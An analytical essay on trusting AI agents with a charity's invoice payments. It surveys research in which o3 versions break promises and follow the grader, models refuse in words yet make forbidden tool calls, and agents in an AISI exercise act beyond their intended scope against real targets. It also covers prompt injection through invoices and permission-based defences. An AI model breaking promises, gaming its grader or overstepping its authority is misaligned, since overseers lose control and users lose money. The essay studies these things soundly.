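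Hieronymi accepts that people would call it trust when Holton's drama student decides to fall despite her doubts, but thinks another example shows what this kind of trust lacks. A friend accused of a serious mistake asks you to trust her when she says she didn't make it. If you only act as though she were innocent, you give her the benefit of the doubt, but she was asking you to believe her.

Like the reasons that get you to the restaurant, limits on what the agent can do make it sensible to take a risk without making success more likely. They are not strictly a ground, in the sense of a reason to expect success, but they reduce how strong a ground the treasurer needs. Suppose the agent saves her £90 worth of time. If a failure would cost £1,500, using the agent is worthwhile as long as the chance of failure is below 6 per cent (90 ÷ 1,500). If a failure would cost £20,000, the chance has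 to be below 0.45 per cent. A modest record might be enough to support the first figure, but the second would take much more evidence.

### What trained models pursue

Goodwill, an interest in the relationship and a commitment would each have to affect which goals the agent pursues. Companies train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a grader (usually another program) scores it, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model could score well because it does what users want, or because it works out what the grader rewards and does that. As long as the grader rewards what users want, the two kinds of model behave identically.

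In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart. The team, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Neither set described how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate.

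Each copy then took a coding test in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete the task. The table shows how often the copies broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Before this extra training, the late version had broken the promise about as often as in the 87 per cent condition.

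The team also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. In the documents, the grader preferred one style, while users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law were described as favouring the other. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions followed the grader's preference more strongly. The results changed little during training when the conflict was between two of the other parties, so later versions probably hadn't just become better at absorbing documents. Models that had learned to cheat on coding tests also followed the grader more. In one of them, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the same model without that training.

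These results are worrying, but the o3 figures come from a single training run, and most of the tests were short coding tasks. The results don't show that an agent a charity could buy today would break its promises.

The results do suggest that an agent's promise is a weak reason to rely on it without some evidence about what makes the agent keep it, even on Hawley's account, which allows any motive. They also fit oddly with Hardin's account, because the late version behaved as if it had a stake in the grader's approval rather than the treasurer's. The treasurer would benefit only as long as the grader's standards matched her own, just as you benefit from a neighbour who clears the snow for her own car.

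### The company behind the agent

The agent may have no stake in keeping the treasurer's business, but the company that sells it does, so Hardin's account applies naturally to the company. The company wants her to renew her subscription, it can keep records of their dealings, and the relationship has no fixed end. It would also lose more than one subscription if she told other charities that its agent had sent money to a fraudster.

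This helps her only if the company wants what she wants and can make the agent do it. A dog breeder who depends on his reputation has good reason to sell gentle dogs, but he must also know how to breed them. Similarly, a company can want an honest agent and fail to train one. In the o3 experiment, late versions often followed the grader even when the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted something else.

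The company's interests may also diverge from the treasurer's. Suppose the company charges suppliers a fee for early payment, and its agent pays those suppliers first. The treasurer has no breach to complain about, as with the bookkeeper who favours his brother's firm. The company may also prefer an agent that pays all 40 invoices to one that holds back six with questions, because finished jobs look better in its advertising. Hardin's ground is weak in these cases because the treasurer can't threaten to leave over something she doesn't notice.

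Often one company, the developer, trains the model, and another, the deployer, uses it to build a payment product that it sells to charities. The treasurer is the deployer's customer, and the developer may never have heard of her.

Evidence on this conflict is thin. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models from nine providers on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, including "commercial optimisation at user expense". It grouped this behaviour with other forms of manipulation, such as emotional exploitation. The models' average score was lowest for this group, at 3.52 out of 5, and individual models ranged from about 2.4 to 4.9. The group score doesn't isolate commercial pressure. But presumably all nine providers want to keep their customers, so wanting to keep customers isn't enough to reliably produce models that treat users well.

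Legal liability can bring the deployer's interests closer to the treasurer's. Petrova and Burden mention that Air Canada was liable after its chatbot invented a policy on bereavement fares. A deployer that has to repay misdirected money has a reason to prevent such losses even if the treasurer is about to cancel. Liability also gives her grounds to rely on the deployer for a refund, but that is a different task from paying the invoices correctly.

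### Whether good conduct carries over

The treasurer's most obvious reason to rely on the agent is its record of paying ordinary invoices. How far that record justifies relying on it for other tasks depends partly on whether good conduct on one kind of task predicts good conduct on another.

The most encouraging evidence comes from OpenAI. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5 per cent of a model's usual training data with health conversations, in which they rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. Compared with a model that had the same amount of ordinary training, the new model did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, by an average of 11.3 percentage points. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 14 to 40 per cent, a large improvement, though the score is still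 mediocre. The training must have changed something more general than how the model behaves in health conversations.

However, when the same team compared OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on many tests of good conduct, the average correlation between tests was only 0.107, where 1 would mean that every test ranked the models in the same order. Petrova and Burden found that models that did well on one of 37 behaviours tended to do well on the others, with a much higher average correlation of 0.54. A single general factor accounted for 60 per cent of the variation, and about half of that factor overlapped with general ability.

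These findings are compatible. Petrova and Burden included weak and strong models from many companies, and one AI judge scored every scenario, which may have made the behaviours look more alike. OpenAI's models have more in common with each other, and the tests came from many sources. Both correlations compare models, so they might help the treasurer choose one, but she also needs to know whether it will behave as well on her next task as it did on her last.

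Results for single models are less reassuring, because a good record in one area can be a bad guide to another. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six models tools such as a patient database, and requests designed to make them misuse those tools. With a neutral system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden tool calls in 98 per cent of runs about human resources, but only 49 per cent of runs about computer infrastructure.

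Models also sometimes refused a request in words while carrying it out with a tool. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 79 per cent of the runs where its final answer was a refusal. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in five open models, most of them small. Of the harmful requests that each model refused in chat, between 10 and 52 per cent led to an unsafe tool call when the model received a matching request with tools available. An agent's good answers about fraud are therefore weak evidence that it will handle a bank transfer properly.

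A safe record can also give the wrong impression of why an agent was safe. Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80 per cent of Cartagena and Teixeira's neutral runs, far more than the other models, but mainly because it usually didn't call any tools. In runs where a model used at least one tool, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11 to 24 per cent of the time. A payment agent has to use its tools, so only those runs resemble its work. Even those runs were attempts at misuse, and an ordinary invoice tests an agent much less.

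Banerjee and Raichura (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, studied how agents worked as well as whether they succeeded. They took 9,191 attempts at software repairs and trained a program to predict success from features such as the number of steps and errors. They measured how similar the features behind these predictions were across attempts, with 1 meaning the same pattern. An agent using the largest Llama model scored 0.35 on repeated attempts at one task, but only 0.07 across different tasks. One using Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 0.8 on both. These are old models, and the software around them also differed, so the comparison is weak evidence of which model is better. But it suggests that watching an agent repeat one task can give a false impression of how it will approach another.

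A user could instead try to predict performance from the abilities a task requires. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) compares this to predicting that an athlete who can jump two metres will fail at three. For invoices, the relevant abilities might include reading poor scans and noticing duplicates. This seems promising for assessing competence, but an agent may be able to do something and still not do it, as with the o3 versions that broke promises they were able to keep.

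### What the training can tell a user

If records are a poor guide, the treasurer might ask how the company trained the agent. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (Baum, Binkytė and colleagues, 2026) argues that the answer shouldn't reassure her much.

Suppose two agents negotiate deals by email and are told never to disclose private messages. One always obeys, and the other obeys only where someone would notice a breach. If the trainers catch every breach, the two agents behave alike and earn the same reward. If the trainers would miss a breach and the deal depends on one, the second agent leaks a message, closes the deal and earns more. Where nobody scores the agents, their behaviour doesn't affect training. Training therefore never favours the agent that always obeys, and sometimes favours the other. Baum and colleagues add that a reward can only penalise a breach, as a fine penalises speeding,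 so a large enough gain could outweigh the penalty even when someone is watching.

Baum and colleagues limit this claim to what training selects for, and they allow that a particular model might still obey everywhere. A model has to generalize from scored cases to new ones somehow, and in Jagadeesh and colleagues' experiment, what the model learned from health conversations generalized broadly. Baum and colleagues could reply that somebody was scoring those tests too.

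Employers have a similar problem, since they can't see how a bookkeeper behaves when nobody is watching. They can still rely on one because they have known many people and have some idea of what honest ones are like. People have much less experience with AI agents, and a new model may differ from the last one.

Even a full list of what a company rewarded would not cover every trait the agent picked up in training. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a small simulation in which reward depended only on the quality of an action. A second trait had no effect on the reward, but it tended to accompany good actions and became more common too. If the best invoice reports in training happened to sound confident, the agent might learn to sound confident about scans it can't read.

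### Evidence that would settle the question

Baum and colleagues argue that no behavioural test can show how a model acts when it believes nobody is watching, because the model may have recognised the test. Højmark and colleagues' method partly avoids this problem by comparing how copies of a model act when they have different beliefs about what the grader rewards. Researchers could use it on a commercial agent, with invoices instead of code. One copy would learn that the grader rewards paying every invoice while users want doubtful ones held back, and another would learn the reverse. If both held back the same doubtful invoices, that would be evidence of a commitment that doesn't depend on the grader.

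This test wouldn't be conclusive. Højmark and colleagues warn that finding no difference may only mean that the documents had little effect, so researchers would also need to test a model known to follow the grader. More advanced models might also detect that someone had altered their beliefs. Evidence from inside the model could help. Gupta and colleagues found an internal signal linked to refusal that was weaker before unsafe tool calls. Researchers given one safe run and one unsafe run could use this signal to identify the unsafe one 76 to 86 per cent of the time, depending on the model. But restoring the signal prevented only some of the unsafe calls, mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all.

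Testing Hardin's ground for trust, the agent's interest in the relationship, requires a different experiment. Researchers could tell an agent either that it will work for the same customer for years or that this is its last job, and separately vary what the grader rewards. If the expected future made no difference to how carefully the agent worked, there would be little reason to think it has an interest in the relationship. To test the influence of the company's interest, they could compare the same agent's choices with and without a fee from certain suppliers.

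To find out how well an agent's results on old tasks predict its results on new ones, someone would have to publish predictions before running the new tasks. Running each task repeatedly would also help. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) scores consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds 90 per cent of the time scores 0.64. One that always fails scores 1. Consistent failure is useful to know about, because a treasurer who knows that the agent can't read handwritten invoices can do those herself. The paper also measures whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. If it does, the treasurer can use that confidence to decide which invoices to check.

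The treasurer can test the limits without knowing anything about the agent's goals. She can ask a supplier she knows well to help, try to pay them £1,501, and see whether the payment program blocks it.

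## How much to fix by permissions and how much to leave to judgement

The treasurer's £1,500 limit holds whatever the agent is like, but if she fixed every detail of the payments that way, she would hardly need an agent. She would have to read every invoice herself to enter the 40 account numbers and 40 amounts in the payment program, and the agent would only send those payments.

Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone have studied delegation between software agents since the 1990s. They distinguish closed delegation, where the truster specifies the action, from open delegation, where the truster gives a goal and the trustee works out how to reach it. "Send £450 to this account" is closed, and "keep our suppliers happy" is very open. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) summarises their view of delegation as one agent relying on another for an action or a goal, a definition that covers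 both kinds.

Permissions suit closed delegation, because a simple program can check each action against a list of permitted ones. The more open the request, the harder it is to write that list before the work starts.

### The case for enforcing the scope from outside

Security engineers don't want the agent's own judgement to be the last barrier, because text in an invoice can change that judgement. David C thinks developers can make attacks harder by trying to detect planted instructions, training the model to give priority to its user, or marking which parts of its input are data. But he says each of these measures adds a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that has none. Filtering out phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" is even weaker, since an attacker can reword them endlessly. He says a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a bad place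 to use a language model.

Even a low failure rate is a problem when someone is looking for the failures. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) that if a guard correctly refuses unauthorised requests 99 per cent of the time, attackers can exploit the remaining 1 per cent. Suppose a fraudster sends 100 differently worded invoices, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of fooling the agent. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If the bank refuses all transfers to unlisted accounts, sending more invoices won't improve the fraudster's chance of being paid into one.

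David C also passes on a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A supplier can't take money out of the charity's account, so an agent that has read the supplier's invoice shouldn't be able to either. The rule is safe, but applied strictly, it would stop any agent from paying an invoice it had read. Having a second agent read the invoice doesn't fully solve the problem, because its report still contains information from the supplier.

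Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, propose hiding dangerous tools until the agent needs them. An agent that only has to summarise an email does not need tools that send, forward or delete messages. Their system shows a risky tool only when using it is a step towards the goal and a trusted source has authorised its use. On their own benchmark, this stopped planted text from triggering the risky tools it targeted, and tests with seven commercially hosted models showed the same pattern. The protection collapsed when they let planted text forge the authorisation.

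### The case for leaving room

Baier would reply that nobody can list everything a useful task will require, as with the child who finds the mailbox sealed. Christodorescu and colleagues, who are security researchers, give examples of this in computing. The developer of a phone app knows what the app is for and can list its permissions beforehand, but an agent has only a request in ordinary language, and the next request may be quite different.

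One example is the request "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". GitLab is a site where programmers keep track of their work, and an issue is a page about one problem. The permissions are easy to work out, because the agent only needs to open that page and post a comment. Suppose the user then asks for a summary of the issue, and the agent finds that the issue depends on a second one and summarises both. Most users would be glad of this, but an agent permitted to read only issue 745 could not have done it.

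Text that an agent reads during a task can change what it does, both in ordinary use and in prompt injection. Christodorescu and colleagues say the two differ in where the text came from and how much it changed the task. They don't think agents should ignore every instruction they find. An agent learns to use an unfamiliar tool by following the tool's documentation, and people often make vague requests because they expect the agent to discover the details.

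Permissions also don't prevent bad choices within the limits, such as paying the same bill twice. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from management research for the range of instructions a subordinate carries out without thinking critically. A treasurer who relied only on permissions would treat every permitted payment as falling within that zone.

I think the engineers are right that permissions should set the final limit on what an agent can do, and Baier is right that the agent needs discretion within that limit. Some requests still need permissions that nobody can write in advance, and several research groups have tried to get software to work those permissions out.

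### From a request to a permitted action

A task-scoped system gives an agent permissions for one task rather than for as long as the agent is running. Suppose the treasurer types, "Pay the invoices in this folder to the accounts in our register." A system of this kind might proceed as follows:

1. The software turns her request into permissions: read this folder, look up accounts in the register, and make payments within the charity's limits.
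2. The agent reads an invoice and proposes a tool call, such as a payment of £450 to a particular account. No money moves yet.
3. The software compares the call with the permissions. It checks, for example, that the agent may use the payment tool and hasn't reached the limit.
4. The software traces the call's arguments, which are the values the agent has filled in. The account number has to come from the register, while the amount may come from the invoice.
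5. If the call passes, the software makes the payment and records it. Otherwise, it refuses and gives the agent the reason, so that the agent can continue with the other invoices.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Dolabehera Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) explains why the system needs both the third and fourth steps. One record shows who gave authority to whom, and another shows where each piece of content came from. An email inbox belongs in both, since an agent needs authority to read it and may find planted instructions there. If the software checked only authority, it would let the agent use the treasurer's permission to pay a fraudster. If it checked only the source of the content, it couldn't tell whether the treasurer had asked for any payments.

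### Four systems compared

CaMeL (2025), from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, has the model start by writing a short program that would complete the task. Other software can then examine what the program does and how data moves through it. An invoice, for example, can supply a value for the program to use, but it can't add a new step.

*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes IntentCap, a system that controls which source may supply each value in an agent's tool call. The paper divides the agent's input into the user's request, the workflow instructions, the tool descriptions, and what the agent observes as it works. In its example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and report the results in a named repository (a store of code and related files). Text from the PDFs may appear in the report, but only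 the user's request can supply the repository's name. If hidden text in a PDF names a different repository, IntentCap refuses the call because nothing in the request supports that name. The same rule blocks the call if the agent mistakes a table heading for the repository's name.

IntentCap uses a language model to propose the permissions for each task, so a person doesn't have to write them. An ordinary program then checks that the proposal only narrows what the user authorised. A manipulated model could propose something foolish, but it couldn't approve its own proposal.

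*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) runs two checks before each call. The path check looks for a recorded route by which untrusted text or secret data could reach a risky action, and for a way to cut that route. The authority check lists the call's concrete effects and compares them with what the user's request authorised. If the path check would block a call but the authority check approves it, the version tested can let the call through. The full mathematical guarantees apply to a stricter version, which the paper didn't test.

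*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system that issues a separate permit for every call an agent makes. In its sample banking policy, a permit covers one payment, expires after 30 seconds, and is available only if the agent has already obtained permission to check the balance. The agent must also state a purpose from an approved list. A misled agent could state an approved purpose falsely, so the policy also requires support for the recipient from a trusted source, such as the user naming them. It therefore rejects a payee who appears only in a planted transaction record.

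AgentCap also gives each agent a conduct score, which starts at 0.8. Each refusal or suspicious result multiplies the score by 0.7, and each normal result closes 1 per cent of the gap between the score and 1. The sample policy requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money, so if the charity used these settings, one refusal would reduce the score to 0.56 and stop all payments. The agent would then need 79 normal results to get back to 0.8. This would be sensible after an attack, but harsh if the agent had only misread a digit.

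AgentDojo, the main benchmark for these systems, has 97 ordinary tasks in banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack, and 949 cases with planted instructions. The table shows the results for three of the systems, with the rate for an undefended agent before each arrow. IntentCap used a different kind of test.

| System | Model and test | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
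| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CaMeL | GPT-5.6 Luna, worst type of attack | 100% → 36.1% | 73.8% → 57.0% |
| PACE | GPT-5.6 Luna, worst type of attack | 100% → 8.1% | 73.8% → 72.1% |
| AgentCap | GPT-5.4, all attacks | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% |
| IntentCap | Replay of recorded events | 0 of 3,746 | No live test |

The AgentCap figures aren't comparable with those for PACE and CaMeL because Li and colleagues report the success rate of the most effective type of attack against each system, while Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao report the rate across all attacks. CaMeL's results also come from the developers of a rival system, so they would be more convincing if independent researchers replicated them.

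CaMeL did much worse on another benchmark, AgentDyn. With two of the three models that Li and colleagues used, it completed no tasks, and with the third it completed 3.75 per cent. Undefended agents completed between 63 and 75 per cent. Part of the reason may be that a program written at the start doesn't help when the next step depends on something the agent hasn't read yet. If so, Baier would predict this difficulty, since CaMeL tries to settle in advance what has to be left to the agent's judgement.

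Li and colleagues also tested each part of PACE separately on a smaller set of cases, using the model Qwen-3.8-27B. On AgentDojo, the undefended agent completed 76.8 per cent of tasks. The path check and the authority check each stopped every attack on their own, but task completion fell to 13.6 per cent with the path check and 64.6 per cent with the authority check. Checking whether the user authorised an action seems to let the agent complete far more tasks than blocking every risky action that untrusted text might have influenced.

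PACE's effect on task completion may not be small everywhere. It lowered completion by at most three percentage points on each full benchmark, but by half, from 66.7 to 33.3 per cent, on the smaller set of AgentDyn cases. An automated search for new attacks succeeded in 21 of 30 cases against an undefended agent and in none against PACE. With so few cases, the true success rate against PACE could still be as high as 11 per cent, and a determined attacker might search for longer.

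On AgentDojo, AgentCap reduced completion of ordinary tasks more when there was no attack, by 3.1 points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4. On InjecAgent, a second benchmark, completion fell by 11.7 and 5.9 points without an attack, and by slightly more, 11.9 and 7.6 points, with one. These results are from single runs, so small differences may be due to chance.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote their policies by hand for each kind of work. They compared AgentCap with Progent, an earlier system in which a model writes the policy when a request arrives. With GPT-4o, AgentCap completed 78 per cent of ordinary AgentDojo tasks and Progent 68 per cent. Progent's policies often allowed only the values the model had predicted, so they blocked legitimate calls with other values. People also make mistakes with policies, and AgentCap's policy checker found a customer-service rule that prevented agents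 from ever getting permission to delete a customer's record.

IntentCap's result of zero is impressive, but Zheng and colleagues got it by replaying recorded events and didn't measure how often attacks succeed against a working agent. The replay does show that the checker depends heavily on keeping the four sources separate. When they pooled the sources into one trusted source, the checker accepted 94 per cent of the events it should have refused.

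With GPT-4o, attacks got past AgentCap in 5.1 per cent of AgentDojo cases. In some, the policy left an argument unprotected or didn't mark a source as untrusted. In others, the attacker wanted the agent to write something rather than use a tool, and a system that checks only tool calls can't prevent that. An invoice could therefore lead the charity's agent to report that a supplier had confirmed its new account by telephone. No money would move, but the treasurer might believe the report and update the register herself.

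### Permitted, but not entrusted

If the treasurer has told the agent to use the register, AgentCap or IntentCap should refuse to pay the invoice with unfamiliar bank details, because the new account number appears only in the invoice. They would refuse whether a fraudster had forged the invoice or the supplier had really changed banks, because tracing where a number came from doesn't show whether it is right.

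Suppose the agent then proposes to pay the old account. The payment passes every check, because the number comes from the register, the supplier is on the list and the amount is within the limit. It is still wrong, because the old account may be closed. The treasurer allowed the agent to pay that account, but she entrusted it with the charity's money and its good standing with suppliers, and this payment might not serve either.

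She could add a rule that blocks payment when the account on an invoice differs from the one in the register. That would be sensible, and it would turn a judgement into a permission. But the next invoice might list the right account and charge for chairs that never arrived, or be meant for another charity with a similar name. She can add rules for those cases too, but she has to think of them first.

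A careless request can authorise too much. If the treasurer had written, "Pay each supplier using the details on its invoice," she would have authorised the system to take the account number from the invoice. A system that followed her instruction literally would have no reason to stop a payment to the fraudster.

Castelfranchi and Falcone's analysis of help explains why some departures from a request are welcome and others aren't. They consider trustees who do more than the truster asked, achieve the same result in a different way, or set the request aside to serve an interest the truster didn't mention. The table applies their terms to the charity.

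| Kind of help | What the agent might do | Would the payment program stop it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Literal help | Pay the 40 invoices as asked | No |
| Over-help | Also renew an insurance policy that is about to lapse | Yes, the agent can't sign contracts |
| Critical help | Combine three small invoices from one supplier into a single payment | No |
| Hyper-critical help | Pay nothing, because the charity needs the money for Friday's wages | No, the agent is free not to pay |

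The permissions don't separate good help from bad, because they block the renewal, which the treasurer might have welcomed, but let the agent withhold every payment. Limits on what an agent can do can't make it act. Hyper-critical help also requires the most knowledge, since the agent has to be right about interests that the treasurer hasn't described. An agent that is worried about the wages should tell her rather than decide for her.

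Iyer and Suresh Babu acknowledge this limit in their own system, which doesn't prevent an agent from misusing a tool after legitimate authorisation or from giving an authorised tool bad arguments. Surapani and colleagues identify another gap, in limits on the combined effect of many actions. The charity's £20,000 cap sets such a limit for money. It is harder to write a similar cap for information, for example to stop an agent that is allowed to write to individual donors from gradually revealing the whole donor list.

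### Agents that went beyond their remit

In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found agents using access it had given them for purposes it hadn't intended. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity exercise that the institute ran 122 times in July with several models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions in total outside the intended scope, aimed at real people and organisations. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Seventeen of the actions came from Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs.

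AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off some safety filters. It hadn't specifically told them not to use the internet in other ways, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction. The agents didn't break out of the isolated system in which AISI ran them, but AISI had intended a narrower scope than it enforced. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls this an authority failure, as opposed to a containment failure, in which an agent defeats the controls around it.

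Mistakes in the set-up explain part of this. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the exercise without exceeding the intended scope. But agents also exceeded that scope in runs where they had the information they needed. AISI says it can't be certain when the agents understood that their actions were real.

Staying on task didn't keep agents within their limits either. In September, Anthropic reported on other cybersecurity incidents in which its models took harmful actions while still trying to solve the exercises it had given them, though some tried to end the task. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to carry out a cyberattack.

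Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes a milder set of cases, some of them from ordinary work inside the company. Claude models submitted a sensitive form on a real website when they shouldn't have, and got around restrictions on data. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

Both sides of the argument can use these incidents. Engineers can say that tighter limits on internet access would have prevented much of the trouble. AISI is now building such limits, having concluded that containment shouldn't depend on a model choosing not to test its boundaries. Baier's side can say that AISI left unsaid what anyone would leave unsaid with a human trainee. Locksmithing teachers don't usually tell their students not to commit burglary, but they have grounds for expecting students to know this. AISI's grounds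 for expecting similar understanding from the agents turned out to be too weak. A truster can safely leave more unsaid when there is better evidence of an agent's judgement.

### What would show where the line should lie

One way to draw the line is by the stakes. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) defines a "delegation envelope", the set of actions an agent may take without asking. An action is inside the envelope if the probability that it satisfies the user's meaning and the relevant rules meets a threshold. That threshold never falls as the possible harm rises. A draft email might need a probability of 80 per cent and a payment 99.9 per cent. The definition is useful only if somebody can estimate these probabilities accurately.

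The benchmark results give a rough idea of when strict checks are worthwhile. Suppose the agent saves the charity £90 on 40 invoices, or £2.25 each, and a successful attack costs the charity £1,500. With GPT-5.4, AgentCap lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks by 7.2 percentage points, which would cost about 16p an invoice. It also removed each attack's 33.2 per cent chance of success, which would save an average of about £498 per invoice containing an attack. On these figures, the checks save more than they cost if more than about one invoice in 3,000 contains an attack.

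Real invoices may not resemble AgentDojo tasks, so nobody should rely on that figure. It does show that the treasurer needs to know how common attacks are. A benchmark can't measure this because its designers choose how many attacks to include. Attacks could also become more common if fraudsters learned that charities had stopped checking.

Researchers should measure the cost of strictness as carefully as they measure attacks. Iyer and Suresh Babu report an over-block rate, the share of tasks requiring authorisation that fail because the agent never saw a tool it legitimately needed. They also let the operator choose how strongly to avoid risky tools. Their system scores each possible route to the goal as

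number of steps + λ × total risk,

and chooses the lowest score. An irreversible action such as a payment counts as 4 units of risk, and a reversible change counts as 1. With their default λ of 2, an irreversible action adds 8 to the score, so the system prefers a harmless route unless it is at least eight steps longer. An experiment can show what each value of λ costs in time and failed tasks, but the operator still has to decide how much risk to accept.

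None of these measures counts actions that pass every check but that the user would have stopped. An experiment could count them by giving agents with tighter or looser permissions ordinary batches of invoices that contain surprises, such as a duplicate bill, a closed account, or a charge for undelivered goods. People who had written the requests would judge what each agent did and left undone, without knowing which permissions it had. If agents with looser permissions handled more surprises well, without taking many more harmful actions, that would be evidence for giving agents more discretion.

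Such an experiment should also record what users do after they delegate. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) proposes tracking what people hand over, what they inspect and when they take back control. It suggests that someone who delegates broadly but steps in promptly may oversee an AI system better than someone who delegates little and checks nothing.

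The treasurer could start with a simpler record. Each month, she could note the payments the program refused that she would have allowed, and those it allowed that she would have refused. If the program refused many good payments, she would have a reason to loosen a limit. Bad payments would be harder to interpret, because she would have to work out whether a new rule could have caught them or whether the agent should have used better judgement.

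## When a human should approve, check and withdraw authority

The treasurer has limited what the agent can pay, but she may also want to check the payments it makes within those limits. Philosophers disagree about whether someone who keeps checking on a trustee really trusts them.

### Whether checking shows a lack of trust

Baier wrote that trust is "a fragile plant" which may not survive an inspection of its roots. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who trusts another person to drive straight home after work, then secretly follows the car all the way. The follower seems to have stopped trusting the driver. A quick glance presumably wouldn't end the trust, but it is hard to say how much checking is too much.

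The philosopher J. Adam Carter distinguishes limiting the damage a betrayal would do from reducing the chance that it happens. A parent who lends a teenager the car for a summer job can buy extra insurance and still trust the teenager, but a parent who follows in another car probably doesn't trust them.

Carter's distinction doesn't fit every case. If your colleague has promised to bring lunch and you pack a sandwich in case she forgets, you are only limiting the damage, yet on Hawley's definition you distrust her. The difference may be that you no longer depend on her for lunch, while the insured parent still depends on the teenager to drive safely.

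A truster can also trust someone within a scope and check matters just outside it. The follower was checking what he had trusted the driver to do. The treasurer, however, never left it to the agent to decide whether a supplier has changed banks. Phoning a supplier about a new account is her own job, and doing so implies nothing about how well she thinks the agent does its job.

Some coding agents, which write and run software, already work like this. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists Codex, GitHub Copilot's agent mode and Claude Code among those that can run freely inside a sandbox (an isolated part of the computer) and interrupt the user only when an action would reach outside the sandbox.

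When the treasurer rereads payments to familiar accounts, that is a check within the scope of trust. Such checks can provide the evidence that Hardin thought trust needs, and the treasurer's main reason to limit them is the time they take.

### Why approving every action fails

A user could make the agent ask before every action, but people soon stop reading the requests. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published by Anthropic in March 2026, Claude Code users accepted 93 per cent of its permission requests. Vonk (2026) reports in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* that the figure was 97 per cent by August.

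A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, since most requests may deserve approval. But users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code showed them, perhaps because they read plans more closely than single commands, or because plans need changing more often.

An experiment by Anthropic gives stronger evidence. Wallstreetcn's *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏*, a Chinese news report, says that 1,053 paid testers did coding tasks with the agent. Partway through, the researchers replaced one permission request with an obviously dangerous command, which 13.6 per cent of testers blocked. The share fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews actions in place of the user, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

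The testers did poorly enough that a treasurer shouldn't count on catching a bad payment among dozens of good ones, even though the testers had little to lose and Anthropic sells the product that did better. In Anthropic's March tests, auto mode missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of steps compared with 5 per cent for new users.

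Anthropic thinks users had switched from approving each step to stepping in when something went wrong, which could be a sensible way to supervise. But *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) notes that the default setting required approval for every action, so some users may just have been changing it to suit themselves.

Other evidence suggests that attention declines too. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents in 2025. Their approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8 per cent in the later half. Comments per review fell by 22 per cent from the first tenth to the last. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months. The agents may have improved, which would justify some of the leniency, but the study did not directly measure code quality.

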